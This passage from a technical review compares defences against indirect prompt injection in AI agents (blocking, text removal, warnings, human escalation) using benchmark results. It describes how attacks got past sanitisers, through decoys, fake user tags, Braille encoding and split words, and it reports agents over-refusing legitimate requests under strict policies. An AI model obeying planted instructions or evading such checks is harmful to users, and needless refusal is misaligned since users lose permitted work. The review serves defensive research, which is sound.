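Mayoral-Vilches also ran the alias3-micro agent on part of AgentDojo, with and without its detector as a guard. The guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. The same model's detector had flagged none of 70 harmless documents in the document test above, so having no false positives on a small set of controls did not guarantee that the agent's work would be unaffected.

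Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. The guard prevented a hijack in about 19% of attacked runs and lost the task in about 31% of ordinary ones. If 1% of 10,000 tasks were attacked, the guard would prevent about 19 hijacks and lose about 3,100 ordinary tasks, or roughly 165 lost tasks for each hijack prevented. The test included only 32 ordinary tasks, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger, but a negligible loss is implausible.

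Some false alarms come from the detector's reaction to tools instead of text. Zheng and colleagues went through StepGuard's 307 false positives on five sets of recorded agent runs and assigned each to a main cause:

| Cause of the false positive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor planning or irrelevant content mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
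| Authorised action involving an outside party | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised request | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The largest group is a problem for anyone who uses an agent for consequential work. A guard that tends to flag payment tools will interfere most with users who want to make payments. These counts come from recorded runs, so they measure the guard's errors, not how many live tasks fail because of them.

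Zheng and colleagues measured the live effect of reducing such errors. During training, they gave extra weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. This raised utility over ordinary training by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 points on AgentDyn, while ASR rose by only 0.3 points on each. The response to a flag stayed the same, so the improvement came from the guard's judgement alone.

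A guard's threshold can matter as much as its training. Mou and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a guard on 1,220 recorded AgentDojo steps, of which 868 were safe. Based on the accuracy and detection rates they report, GPT-4o flagged about 62% of the safe steps when its middle rating, "controversial", counted as unsafe. When that rating counted as safe, the figure fell to about 21%, and GPT-4o still caught 99% of the unsafe steps. TS-Guard flagged about 7% of the safe steps when "controversial" counted as unsafe, but it caught only 53% of the unsafe steps when the rating counted as safe. A team that blocks on a middle rating should therefore check how its own guard uses that rating.

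### Triggering a block on purpose

If flagged text stops a task, anyone who can put text in front of the agent can stop the task by writing something the detector will flag. This denial-of-service attack is easier than hijacking the agent, because the attacker doesn't need to evade the detector or get the model to follow injected instructions. The attacker can copy a well-known injection phrase, which a better detector will flag more reliably.

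The type of block determines how much the user loses. Suppose an inbox search returns ten messages as one output, and one of them, sent by a stranger, is flagged. Withholding the whole output hides the other nine. Ending the run stops the user's task, and because the message is still in the inbox, it can also stop the next task that searches there. A competitor could plant a line in a product review so that shopping agents never see the page. Screening each message or review separately can limit the loss to the attacker's own text, though the task still suffers if the user needs that text.

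In Mayoral-Vilches's document test, none of the 165 attacks drew an extra tool request from the Qwen agent, but the user lost a task for each of the 21 attacks that the detector flagged. Being caught therefore let the attacker disrupt the user's work, which the injection itself could not do.

Action gates offer some protection, because planted text that the agent ignores doesn't produce a bad call for the gate to refuse. But the text can still distort the guard's judgment of later calls. Mou and colleagues found that many guards misjudged harmless calls when an injection appeared earlier in the run, and a quarter of StepGuard's false positives involved suspicious content that the agent had handled safely.

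The attacks in these experiments were meant to hijack agents, so the results do not show how much an attacker could disrupt users' tasks by triggering the defence on purpose. ASR would not reflect this disruption, because a run that stops before the agent does anything harmful counts as a successful defence. The user's loss appears only in utility under attack.

### When harm cannot be undone

The argument for blocking is strongest when a single mistake would be permanent. Sun and colleagues give the examples of an agent deleting backups or overwriting configuration files. An email that discloses a password can't be undone either, and a bank transfer to a stranger may be just as permanent. If the software withholds the attacker's text, the agent cannot act on it, however persuasive it is. A warning would leave the decision to the agent, and removing the hostile lines would work only if the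 software found all of them.

In the GPT-4o results on AgentDojo, returning feedback instead of ending the run raises utility by 22 points and ASR by 0.21 points on attacked runs. Ending the run is therefore worth the lost work only if a hijack does more than about 100 times as much harm as a failed task. The 0.21-point difference may come from a single run, so the true ratio could be very different.

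The trade-off is much closer in Sun and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1, which ran two guards in the same framework on ASB's indirect attacks. The agent completed 72.75% of tasks with Tri-Guard, at an ASR of 11.37%, and 52.28% with the stricter TS-Guard, at an ASR of 3.50%. The stricter guard is preferable if a hijack is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a failed task. Almost any unauthorised payment would be that bad, but an unwanted calendar entry might not be.

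These ratios count every hijack as equally harmful, but the harm depends on the tool, so a single rule for all tools is wasteful. A deployment could refuse a flagged transfer outright and still let the agent revise a flagged search.

Stopping can also be unsafe. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight, and the agent cancels the old booking before it reads a flagged page about the new one. Ending the run there leaves the user with no flight. The password example has the same problem, with less at stake. If a task includes an irreversible step, the software should run its checks before that step, while stopping still leaves the user where they started.

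## Can the suspicious text be removed and the task still finished?

Deleting only the planted text would let the agent keep the account number, price or date in the same output, so it could still finish many of the tasks that blocking would stop. Deciding which words to delete is difficult. Researchers have tried four tests: whether the words give orders to an AI, whether they fit the user's request, whether the agent needs them for its next step, and who wrote them.

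### Deleting instructions addressed to an AI

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) applies the old computer security rule that data should not contain executable instructions. Its method deletes every instruction addressed to an AI, without trying to distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones, on the assumption that ordinary tool outputs rarely need them.

A small classifier reads the tool output and labels the tokens (words or parts of words) that belong to an instruction to the AI agent. The software deletes the labelled tokens and passes the rest to the agent. In one training example, an email asks its human recipient to send in an application and make a payment, then tells the recipient's email assistant to send his bank statements to someone else. Only the tokens in the request to the assistant are labelled.

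GPT-4 labelled the training data, 4,000 samples of ordinary instructions and tool use that contained no attacks. A second version, CommandSans\*, was also trained on synthetic tool outputs containing attack text, some with stray characters and HTML tags added. Das and colleagues chose a classifier too limited to follow instructions, so an attacker can't simply order it to skip a passage.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo against its main attack. They compared the results with those of a detector that blocks the agent and a remover trained to delete known attack text rather than any instructions addressed to an AI.

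| Agent's model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| GPT-4o | Blocking detector | 7.22% | 7.80% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | Attack-text remover | 79.38% | 53.95% | 21.92% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans | 74.23% | 63.01% | 5.80% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans\* | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 88.66% | 82.09% | 4.95% |
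| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blocking detector | 8.25% | 7.59% | 0.00% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attack-text remover | 86.60% | 80.82% | 4.95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans | 84.54% | 81.98% | 1.16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans\* | 84.54% | 79.03% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.38% | 64.59% | 16.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blocking detector | 9.28% | 7.59% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack-text remover | 74.23% | 63.65% | 13.91% |
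| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans | 68.04% | 63.12% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans\* | 74.23% | 59.01% | 0.84% |

With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 75 of the 97 tasks with CommandSans\* and 67 with no defence. The improvement is probably noise, because two independent sets of runs could easily differ by eight tasks, and the attack-text remover scored higher still although it stopped far fewer attacks. With CommandSans\*, Claude completed four fewer tasks and Gemini five fewer, which could also be chance. Undefended GPT-4o's score on the same tasks works out at about 81% in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, so the two baselines differ by more than the apparent gain.

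GPT-4o's 17-point gain under attack is easier to believe because it comes from several hundred attacked runs and has an obvious explanation: an agent that isn't hijacked can continue the user's task. Claude and Gemini had less to regain, and both completed slightly fewer attacked tasks with CommandSans\* than with no defence.

GPT-4o went from 67 completed tasks to seven when Qualifire's Sentinel was used as the blocking detector. But Liu's replay study found that Sentinel flagged under 1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and false alarms that rare could not cause such a large drop. A different version, threshold or input format might explain the discrepancy, but the 7.22% completion rate should not be taken as typical of blocking.

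These results are from 2025, and the models tested are now old. The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the agent was to begin with. CommandSans\* prevented about 31 hijacks per 100 attacked runs with GPT-4o but about four with Claude. The deletions could still make an agent fail some tasks even if it already resists most attacks.

The extra training also did not help on every benchmark. On BIPIA, the original CommandSans cut ASR from 57.1% to 13.8%, while CommandSans\* cut it only to 26.5%.

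### Rewriting the output in light of the user's request

CommandSans applies the same rule whatever the user has asked for. The tool-output firewall in *Indirect Prompt Injections* takes the request into account:

1. After each tool call, the software sends the user's request and the tool's output to a second language model.
2. The prompt tells this model to remove any injection that asks for something unrelated to the request, and to keep personal information and the original format.
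3. The model returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the output was safe, and a rewritten output.
4. The agent receives only the rewritten output.

With GPT-4o in both roles, the firewall reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.69% to 0.00% and raised utility under attack from 50.01% to 69.15%. Benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09% in the main results, but to 67.68% in the detailed tables, so the loss was between about 9 and 15 points.

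Blocking did worse than removal in the same experiment. With a ProtectAI detector, the agent completed 41.49% of tasks when there was no attack and 21.14% under attack. That detector raises unusually many false alarms on tool outputs, so the gap between blocking and removal would be smaller with a better one.

The paper examines nine tasks on which the firewall repeatedly reduced benign utility. It attributes two of these losses to the firewall deleting something the agent needed and the other seven to mistakes by the agent. But random mistakes should be about as common without the firewall as with it, so they don't explain a consistent loss. The firewall's rewriting may make an output harder to use even when it keeps every fact the agent needs.

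On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, benign utility rose from 51.73% to 59.09%. Scores varied little between repeated runs, so noise is a less likely explanation than it was for CommandSans. The rewriter may have helped by simplifying long records, but no experiment tested this separately.

The firewall makes an extra model call for every tool output. Without attacks, the AgentDojo run took 1,697 seconds with the firewall and 511 without it. PromptArmor does less rewriting because it deletes text only after its detector flags an output. Its model identifies the injected passage, and the software deletes whatever approximately matches it. According to published results quoted in the firewall paper, PromptArmor had an attack success rate of 0.47% and a utility under attack of 68.68% on AgentDojo, almost the same as the firewall. Those results are for fixed attacks, and the two methods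 performed very differently once the attacks changed.

### Extracting only what the agent needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes choosing which parts of a tool result to keep, rather than which to delete. For example, an agent that needs a colleague's email address may get back a full contact record with a phone number, a description and comments. An attacker can write instructions in the comments, but the agent needs only the email address.

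When the agent proposes a tool call, the ParseData module first has a language model specify the data it expects, its format and any limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the model extracts only the data that fits the specification. If the specification calls for an email address, a sentence planted in the comments doesn't fit and should never reach the agent.

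This does not work when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email that it has to summarise. Yu and colleagues handle those cases with a module called CheckTool:

1. It shows the output to a language model and observes whether the model tries to call a tool.
2. If the model makes no call, the output goes to the agent unchanged.
3. If the model makes a call, the software either rejects the output or asks the model to delete the words that triggered that tool.

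The table gives benign utility, utility under attack and ASR, in that order, for AgentDojo's strongest standard attack.

| Agent's model | No defence | Blocking detector | ParseData, then CheckTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% / 56.27% / 26.45% | 39.18% / 31.40% / 4.11% | 48.45% / 52.37% / 0.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.48% / 35.09% / 22.23% | 34.02% / 24.97% / 5.27% | 28.87% / 26.03% / 0.00% |
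| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% / 65.96% / 29.82% | 37.11% / 36.25% / 6.32% | 45.36% / 47.42% / 0.11% |

The combination stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 38 points, and Llama did worse than it did with the blocking detector. Removing text can disrupt a task as much as blocking does, because an agent can fail just as completely when it loses one value it needs.

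CheckTool accounts for much of Qwen's loss. Qwen completed 63.92% of ordinary tasks with ParseData alone but only 42.27% with CheckTool alone, because CheckTool often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted it. Qwen did best when ParseData could also see the full conversation, completing 72.16% of ordinary tasks. Based on the average attack success rate reported for that version, each of the three attacks tested succeeded at most 2.8% of the time. For Qwen, it seems better to leave CheckTool out unless a hijack would do very serious harm. But giving ParseData the full conversation reduced the share of ordinary tasks Llama completed from 38.14% to 25.77%, so the best setting depends on the model.

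### Pruning web pages by who wrote them

A shopping page mixes the shop's own text with customer reviews, marketplace listings and advertisements. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) limits what a web agent may see and click according to who supplied the content, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection.

Prismata starts from the page's HTML, in which elements contain other elements. A language model works inwards from the outermost element and assigns each part to the site's developer, a user, a hosted business such as a marketplace seller, or an external source. When labelling an element, it sees only that element and the ones that contain it. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it can label everything under it as user content before reading any of the reviews.

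A separate model receives the user's request but none of the page, and selects the sources the task requires. If the user wants to cancel a subscription, the software can remove all reviews and advertisements. If the user wants the best-reviewed bow tie, the reviews remain as text that the agent can read but not click or fill in. Another check disables buttons unrelated to the task, such as one that resets a password. Ordinary code enforces these limits on every action.

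Villa and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, using GPT-5.4-mini and three kinds of malicious pop-up. The average attack success rate, counting any click on the planted link as a success, fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. With no attack, it fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The extra model calls raised the cost of a 20-task run from $1.11 to $1.62, even with caching.

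The method depends on websites having a predictable structure. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages and found that only 1,086 contained something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those, a heading or similar clue came first. Language models labelled the content, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that most pages have enough structure.

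Pop-ups are also an easy case, because a task seldom needs them. Fake reviews are harder, because an agent asked to find the best-reviewed product has to read the reviews, and a dishonest one can influence its choice even if it contains no request for a forbidden action. Villa and colleagues treat this as outside what Prismata can prevent.

### Attacks that survive the deletion

Removing part of an injection can leave a working instruction behind. In one attack on the firewall, a web page contained an obvious decoy labelled as a prompt injection, followed by a request tagged as coming from a verified user. The firewall removed the decoy but kept the request, and its explanation described the tag as legitimate user information. The agent then sent the attacker's link to a colleague.

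Partial deletion may make an attack more effective. In AgentDojo's travel setting, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 11.43% of runs with no defence, 22.14% with CommandSans and 27.86% with the attack-text remover. The deletions may have removed the wording that made the attack look suspicious and left the request itself. With CommandSans\*, the rate was 11.43%, the same as with no defence. This failure in one type of task doesn't show in the large overall improvement for GPT-4o.

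An attack can also succeed after the text is cleaned if the harmful part is not an instruction. On BIPIA's coding questions, Das and colleagues found that CommandSans correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. The attack success rate fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%.

False information is even harder to detect. Suppose a user asks the agent to send something to Doctor John, and a planted line gives the attacker's address as his. The line contains no instruction, the address has the right format, and the agent was going to use that tool anyway. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would let the line through.

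When a general-purpose language model removes the suspicious text, an attacker can also target that model. Das and colleagues tried using GPT-4 as the defence, with the prompt they had used to label their training data. An email included an instruction to skip anything between certain tags, and GPT-4 returned the text with the real attack unmarked. The firewall failed when an attacker wrote an injection in Braille characters. The firewall's model wrote in its explanation that the characters might be hiding something, but it translated them into plain English instead of deleting them. The agent could then read the instruction, and it booked the attacker's hotel.

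*Indirect Prompt Injections* tested the firewall and PromptArmor in AgentDojo's Slack setting with progressively harder attacks. Standard attacks succeeded in 8% of cases against PromptArmor and none against the firewall. The next attacks disguised their request as something harmless, such as a user's note or an entry in a task queue, sometimes with a decoy beside it. In the last stage, a language model revised each failed attack up to ten times, using feedback from the defence. By the end, attacks had succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and 30% against the firewall.

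The firewall's developers ran this comparison themselves, so the gap between the two methods needs independent confirmation. The rise from 0% to 30% is more convincing because they had good reason to want the firewall to work.

Expert attackers tested CommandSans by trying to plant an email that would hijack a simple email agent. They had the source code but not the trained model, and could see which words the defence removed. Across 360 submissions, only two strategies succeeded. One broke up key words with punctuation, as in "se-nd", and the other presented the attack as a notice about company procedure. The overall ASR was 2.82%, compared with 34.37% without the defence. A later version, CommandSans\*, reduced it to 1.69%, but Das and colleagues had trained it to resist the punctuation trick after seeing these attacks.

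This result is encouraging for a small classifier that cannot follow instructions, but the test used a single user request and relied on people instead of an automated search. The figure can't be compared directly with the firewall's 30%.

### Facts that disappear without a trace

Mistaken removal may be harder to notice than a mistaken block, because the agent receives an output that looks normal. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to update an address and the rent payment, and to return some money to a friend. The agent looked up the user's own account number. Although there was no attack, the firewall flagged the mismatch between that number and the landlord's as a possible attempt to redirect the money, and returned an empty string.

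The firewall made a similar mistake with a bill that contained no attack but asked the reader to send money to an account. These two cases contradict the false-positive rate of zero that the paper reports elsewhere. The prompt in both examples is stricter than the published one, so the figures may come from different versions.

The agent doesn't receive the firewall's explanation of each change, so if it gets an empty account number, it can't know that the tool returned a real one. It could then tell the user that no information exists, as in Singh's tests with silently failing tools. The same could happen with a sentence deleted from a longer document, where the gap would be even less visible.

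ParseData could also lose facts because the model has to predict what will matter before the tool runs. Suppose a contact record contains an email address and a comment that the person has left the company. If the specification asks only for an email address, the agent gets one in the correct format but never sees the comment.

A deployment can reduce this risk by replacing removed text with a placeholder that tells the agent what kind of content is missing. It can also keep the original so that the user can check it. Fixed software should write the placeholder, because the rewriter's explanation could carry some of the attacker's wording to the agent. The AgentDojo results above don't measure how often users learn that something was removed, so a task can count as complete even though the agent's answer omits a fact the user would have wanted.

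### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

All these methods have trouble when the user asks the agent to act on someone else's instructions. If a user says "pay this bill" or "do everything on Bob's to-do list", the agent has to follow some instructions in the document while ignoring any an attacker has added.

CommandSans decides which instructions to remove by whether they address the AI assistant. Its GPT-4 labelling prompt includes an example in which Bob's to-do list is followed by an injection that addresses the assistant by name. The correct answer marks only the injection, so an agent working through the list would still see it. But an item that an attacker added to the list in the same style would probably survive too. The rule could also delete legitimate text, such as a project file that tells coding agents how to run the project's tests.

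The firewall checks whether an instruction relates to the user's request, which works well when the request is narrow. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction to transfer money clearly doesn't belong. But if the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, any added item appears to be part of the request. CheckTool seems particularly unsuited to such tasks because it treats text that triggers a tool call as potentially malicious, and items on a to-do list are meant to trigger tool calls.

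Knowing who wrote each part of the tool output would help more than analysing the wording. Prismata can distinguish a site's own instructions from a comment below them, but Villa and colleagues accept that some tasks require the agent to act freely on untrusted content. They suggest future systems could give such work to an isolated agent. For a shared to-do list, it would be simpler to record who added each item and pass the agent only items from people the user has chosen to trust.

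## Does it help to warn the agent?

A warning leaves the whole tool output in place, so there is no need to choose which words to delete, and a false alarm should do less harm than it does with blocking or removal. But when the flag is correct, the only protection is the agent's own judgement.

Some warnings are standing notices, which appear in every run and need no detector. Others are triggered warnings, which the software adds only when a detector flags an output. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an input probe this way. Almost all published measurements are of standing notices.

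### Marking text as untrusted

The simplest standing notices show the model which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this:

- **Delimiting**, the method in AgentDojo's delimiter defence, marks only the start and end of the outside text.
- **Datamarking** repeats a marker all the way through the text, so that "pay the bill" becomes "pay^the^bill", and explains the marker in the system prompt.
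- **Encoding** converts the text to a format such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which capable models can read.

An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the planted text, so that whatever follows seems to come from outside the quotation. Datamarking is harder to fake if the marker is a character that never occurs in ordinary text, because the software can strip any copies from the text before adding its own.

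Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded roughly 50–60% of the time. Telling the model not to obey the document made almost no difference. Delimiters halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not affect the model's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks, but encoding made them much worse, and only GPT-4 could read encoded text reliably. The models date from 2023 and had no tools to misuse, and the attack did not adapt to the defences.

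### Repeating the user's request

Another method repeats the user's original request after every tool output, so the last thing the model reads before it acts is the user's task rather than text from a third party.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* tested this and delimiters with GPT-4o. The table gives benign utility, utility under attack and ASR, in that order.

| Standing notice | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
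|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% / 50.01% / 57.69% | 72.83% / 68.75% / 68.75% |
| Delimiters | 71.66% / 55.64% / 41.65% | 70.08% / 70.08% / 71.17% |
| Repeated request | 85.53% / 67.25% / 27.82% | 73.67% / 67.12% / 69.12% |

On AgentDojo, repeating the request halved the attack success rate and raised utility under attack by 17 points. It may also help when there is no attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated scores from AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs on 76 tasks and found benign utility of 82.9% with the repeated request and 67.1% without it. The two papers report roughly the same benign utility with the repeated request, but their figures for the undefended agent differ by 16 points, so the true gain could be large or close to zero. Debenedetti and colleagues also saw benign utility rise, and suggest that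 repetition emphasizes the user's instructions more.

Neither method helped on Agent Security Bench, possibly because the benchmark counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless. Reminding the agent of the user's task gives it little reason to avoid a tool that looks legitimate.

Results are better for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues found that with repetition, it completed 71.81% of tasks under attack, with an ASR of 5.93%, averaged over their attacks. But against strong attacks, ASR stayed above 10% with either repetition or delimiters, which they consider too high for practical use. Those attacks were also not designed to defeat repetition. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell the model to ignore any later instructions.

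### Google's tests of a warning after the content

Google DeepMind ran the most demanding tests of warnings. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in conversations where the user had mentioned a passport number and then asked for a summary of a calendar invitation. The invitation contained an instruction to copy the number into the event, where the attacker could read it.

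They compared three notices. The first came before the invitation and described injection attacks, with examples. The second, a version of spotlighting, inserted special tokens throughout the invitation. The third, called Warning, came after the invitation and told the model not to expose the user's private information.

Shi and colleagues generated the attacks with three automated methods that repeatedly revised them based on the model's responses. They developed the attacks against Gemini with no defence for the static test and with the notice in place for the adaptive test. The table gives the ASR of whichever method did best.

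| Notice | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples, before the content | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Warning, after the content | 5.8% | 10.8% |

When the agent received no notice, the best attack succeeded every time. The static test made spotlighting look much safer against one attack method than it was. That method's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 18.0% to 82.4% once it could adapt. The Warning was far more resistant to adaptive attacks.

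The warning's position probably accounts for part of the difference. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of injection attacks in the system prompt left ASR at 98.2%, compared with 98.4% for no defence. Placing the same description after the retrieved email reduced ASR to 63.4%, and adding one example of an attack handled correctly reduced it to 19.8%. However, the late position also lowered quality scores for ordinary email summaries from 0.29 to as low as 0.12 on Google's internal scale, while the description in the system prompt hardly changed them.

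The Warning also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had trained to resist injections. In the calendar test, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time without the Warning and 6.2% with it.

These results are narrow because the Warning named the exact harm the test measured. A notice about private information would do little to stop an unwanted purchase, and it could obstruct a user who wants a passport number sent to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the Warning may be overfitted to attacks that need only one extra tool call. Their quality measurements don't cover the Warning, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown.

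### General warnings and specific policies

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured both sides of this trade-off with coding agents, which write software and run tests on it. They made ten pairs of requests, each with a malicious request and a legitimate one that usually involved a similar operation. Both arrived in the same way, through the message from a failing test, so the agent couldn't reject the malicious request just because of where it came from. Each request ran 15 times under each of two standing notices:

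- The **general warning** said that tool outputs and test failures might contain misleading or unsafe instructions, and told the agent to reject harmful requests.
- The **specific policy** prohibited listed types of action, including reading secrets, sending local information elsewhere, changing file permissions and deleting logs.

| Agent's model | Notice | ASR | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
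| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Specific policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Specific policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Claude carried out nearly every malicious request when given the general warning. The specific policy stopped most of them, but it also stopped Claude from carrying out two-fifths of legitimate requests and GPT-5.4-mini from carrying out most of them. The comparison did not test either model without a notice, so it doesn't show how much the general warning achieved by itself.

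Which notice is better depends on how many of these requests are malicious and how much more harm a hijack does than a lost request. If 1 in 100 is malicious, switching Claude from the general warning to the specific policy is worthwhile only if a hijack does more than about 44 times as much harm as a lost request. For GPT-5.4-mini, the threshold is about 123 times. An attack that leaks a company's keys could easily be that harmful. These ratios apply only to requests that resemble attacks, because Fu and colleagues chose legitimate requests that do. The switch would probably disrupt routine coding less.

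A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. At 6% per attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 46% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts with the same text are not fully independent, so the real figure could be lower. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A warning in the prompt reduced the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

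### When a warned agent refuses legitimate work

Some refusals in Fu and colleagues' test came from obeying the policy. It banned changes to the file that lists who may log in to a machine, so neither model ever carried out a legitimate request to add a deployment key to that file. The rule was at fault because it had no exception for authorised changes.

Other refusals went further than the policy required. When asked to register a harmless health check through the software's own interface, both models always did so under the general warning and never under the specific policy, although the listed bans don't appear to cover that request. GPT-5.4-mini also stopped deleting old cache files, although the policy's ban on deletion was aimed at logs and execution histories.

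GPT-5.4-mini's caution was also poorly targeted. Under the specific policy, it carried out 9 of 15 malicious requests to change file permissions but only 2 of 15 legitimate ones. Claude carried out 3 of the malicious requests and all 15 legitimate ones. A notice can therefore make one model better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones but only make another less useful, so a team should test its wording on the model it plans to deploy.

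An overcautious agent may also fail without openly refusing. In Google's tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting reduced one attack method's success rate from 97.6% to 3%, but the model returned an empty response in 67.8% of cases, compared with 7.8% without spotlighting. Those empty responses would count as successes in a security score, although the user received no summary. Shi and colleagues did not see a significant increase in empty responses on harmless emails, and they suggest replacing empty responses with a default message.

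### Does a triggered warning work better?

No published study appears to separate the effect of a triggered warning from that of a standing one. Liu's replay study does not cover warnings, and both Google and Fu et al. tested notices that were present in every run. Feedback after a refused call isn't a substitute, because the gate has already stopped the harmful action when the agent reads the feedback.

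Some of the likely differences follow from arithmetic. A triggered warning can protect the agent only from injections that the detector catches. If detection is unrelated to how persuasive an injection is, then:

ASR with triggered warnings = TPR × ASR when warned + (1 − TPR) × ASR when not warned

Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time without a warning and 10% with one, and the detector catches 82% of injections. The attack would succeed about 17% of the time if the warning appeared only when the detector flagged something, compared with 10% if it always appeared.

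The advantage of warning the agent would be in ordinary work. With a false-positive rate of 1% per output, about 18% of 20-output tasks would contain at least one false flag. If the deployment ended the run on every flag, all of those tasks would fail. If it warned the agent instead, and the agent gave up as often as Claude did under the specific policy, about 7% of tasks would fail. That assumption is pessimistic for harmless outputs such as "Password updated.", which contain no request for the agent to refuse.

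Both calculations assume that agents respond to the two kinds of warning in the same way, which may be wrong. A triggered warning can point to a particular passage and appear right after it, where Google's results suggest notices work best, so it could be more effective than a general warning at the start of the run. But an agent that sees warnings on some outputs might trust the others more, which would make a missed injection more dangerous.

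A test of whether warnings help would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with no warning, with a warning on every tool output, and with the same warning only on flagged outputs. A fourth condition could add the warning to randomly chosen outputs, at the same rate as the detector flags them. If random warnings worked as well as triggered ones, the benefit would come from the reminder and not from the detector. The test would also need legitimate requests that look like attacks, because a warning that makes the agent refuse everything would otherwise look successful.

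## When should a flag go to a person?

Unlike a warning, escalation lets a person refuse a payment that an attacker has tricked the agent into making. How well this works depends on what the person is asked and shown, how often they are interrupted, and whether they are available to answer.

### What should the person be asked?

The software can have a person review the flagged content, the agent's next action or the whole run. Each review requires different information, and each approval gives the agent a different amount of freedom.

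| Question | What the person needs to see | What a "yes" permits |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent trust this content? | The original text with the flagged passage marked, who supplied it, and what the agent plans to do with it | Any later action based on that text |
| Can this action run? | The real effect, recipient and amount, where each value came from, and whether the action can be undone | One action |
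| Should the run continue? | What the agent has already done, why it stopped, and what stopping now would leave unfinished | The rest of the task, or everything up to the next check |

A reviewer who is asked about the content of the poisoned bill should see the bill itself, because the agent's summary could omit the planted line or repeat the attacker's excuse for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends getting the reviewer's own judgement before showing them the agent's recommendation.

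When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the prompt has to describe what the action will really do. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a user who asks a browser agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only button says "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to an attacker. The person approves if the prompt repeats the button's label, but refuses if it shows the transfer, the unfamiliar recipient and the amount from the page's hidden form fields.

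Commands can be just as misleading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be reversed.

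A bare "Continue?" prompt is hard to answer well. In the banking example, the person would need to know that the password has already changed and the bill is still unpaid.

The person reviewing a flag can also do more than approve or reject the action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change an action's details before it runs. Someone who spots a wrong account number could correct it instead of rejecting the payment.

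### Endorsing data instead of approving each call

Prudentia, an agent design from Microsoft, tries to reduce the number of questions the agent asks a person. It uses information-flow tracking, which labels data by source and passes the label on to anything derived from it (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). For example, it labels the user's request as trusted and a stranger's email as untrusted. Once the agent's model reads the email, every tool call it proposes counts as untrusted.

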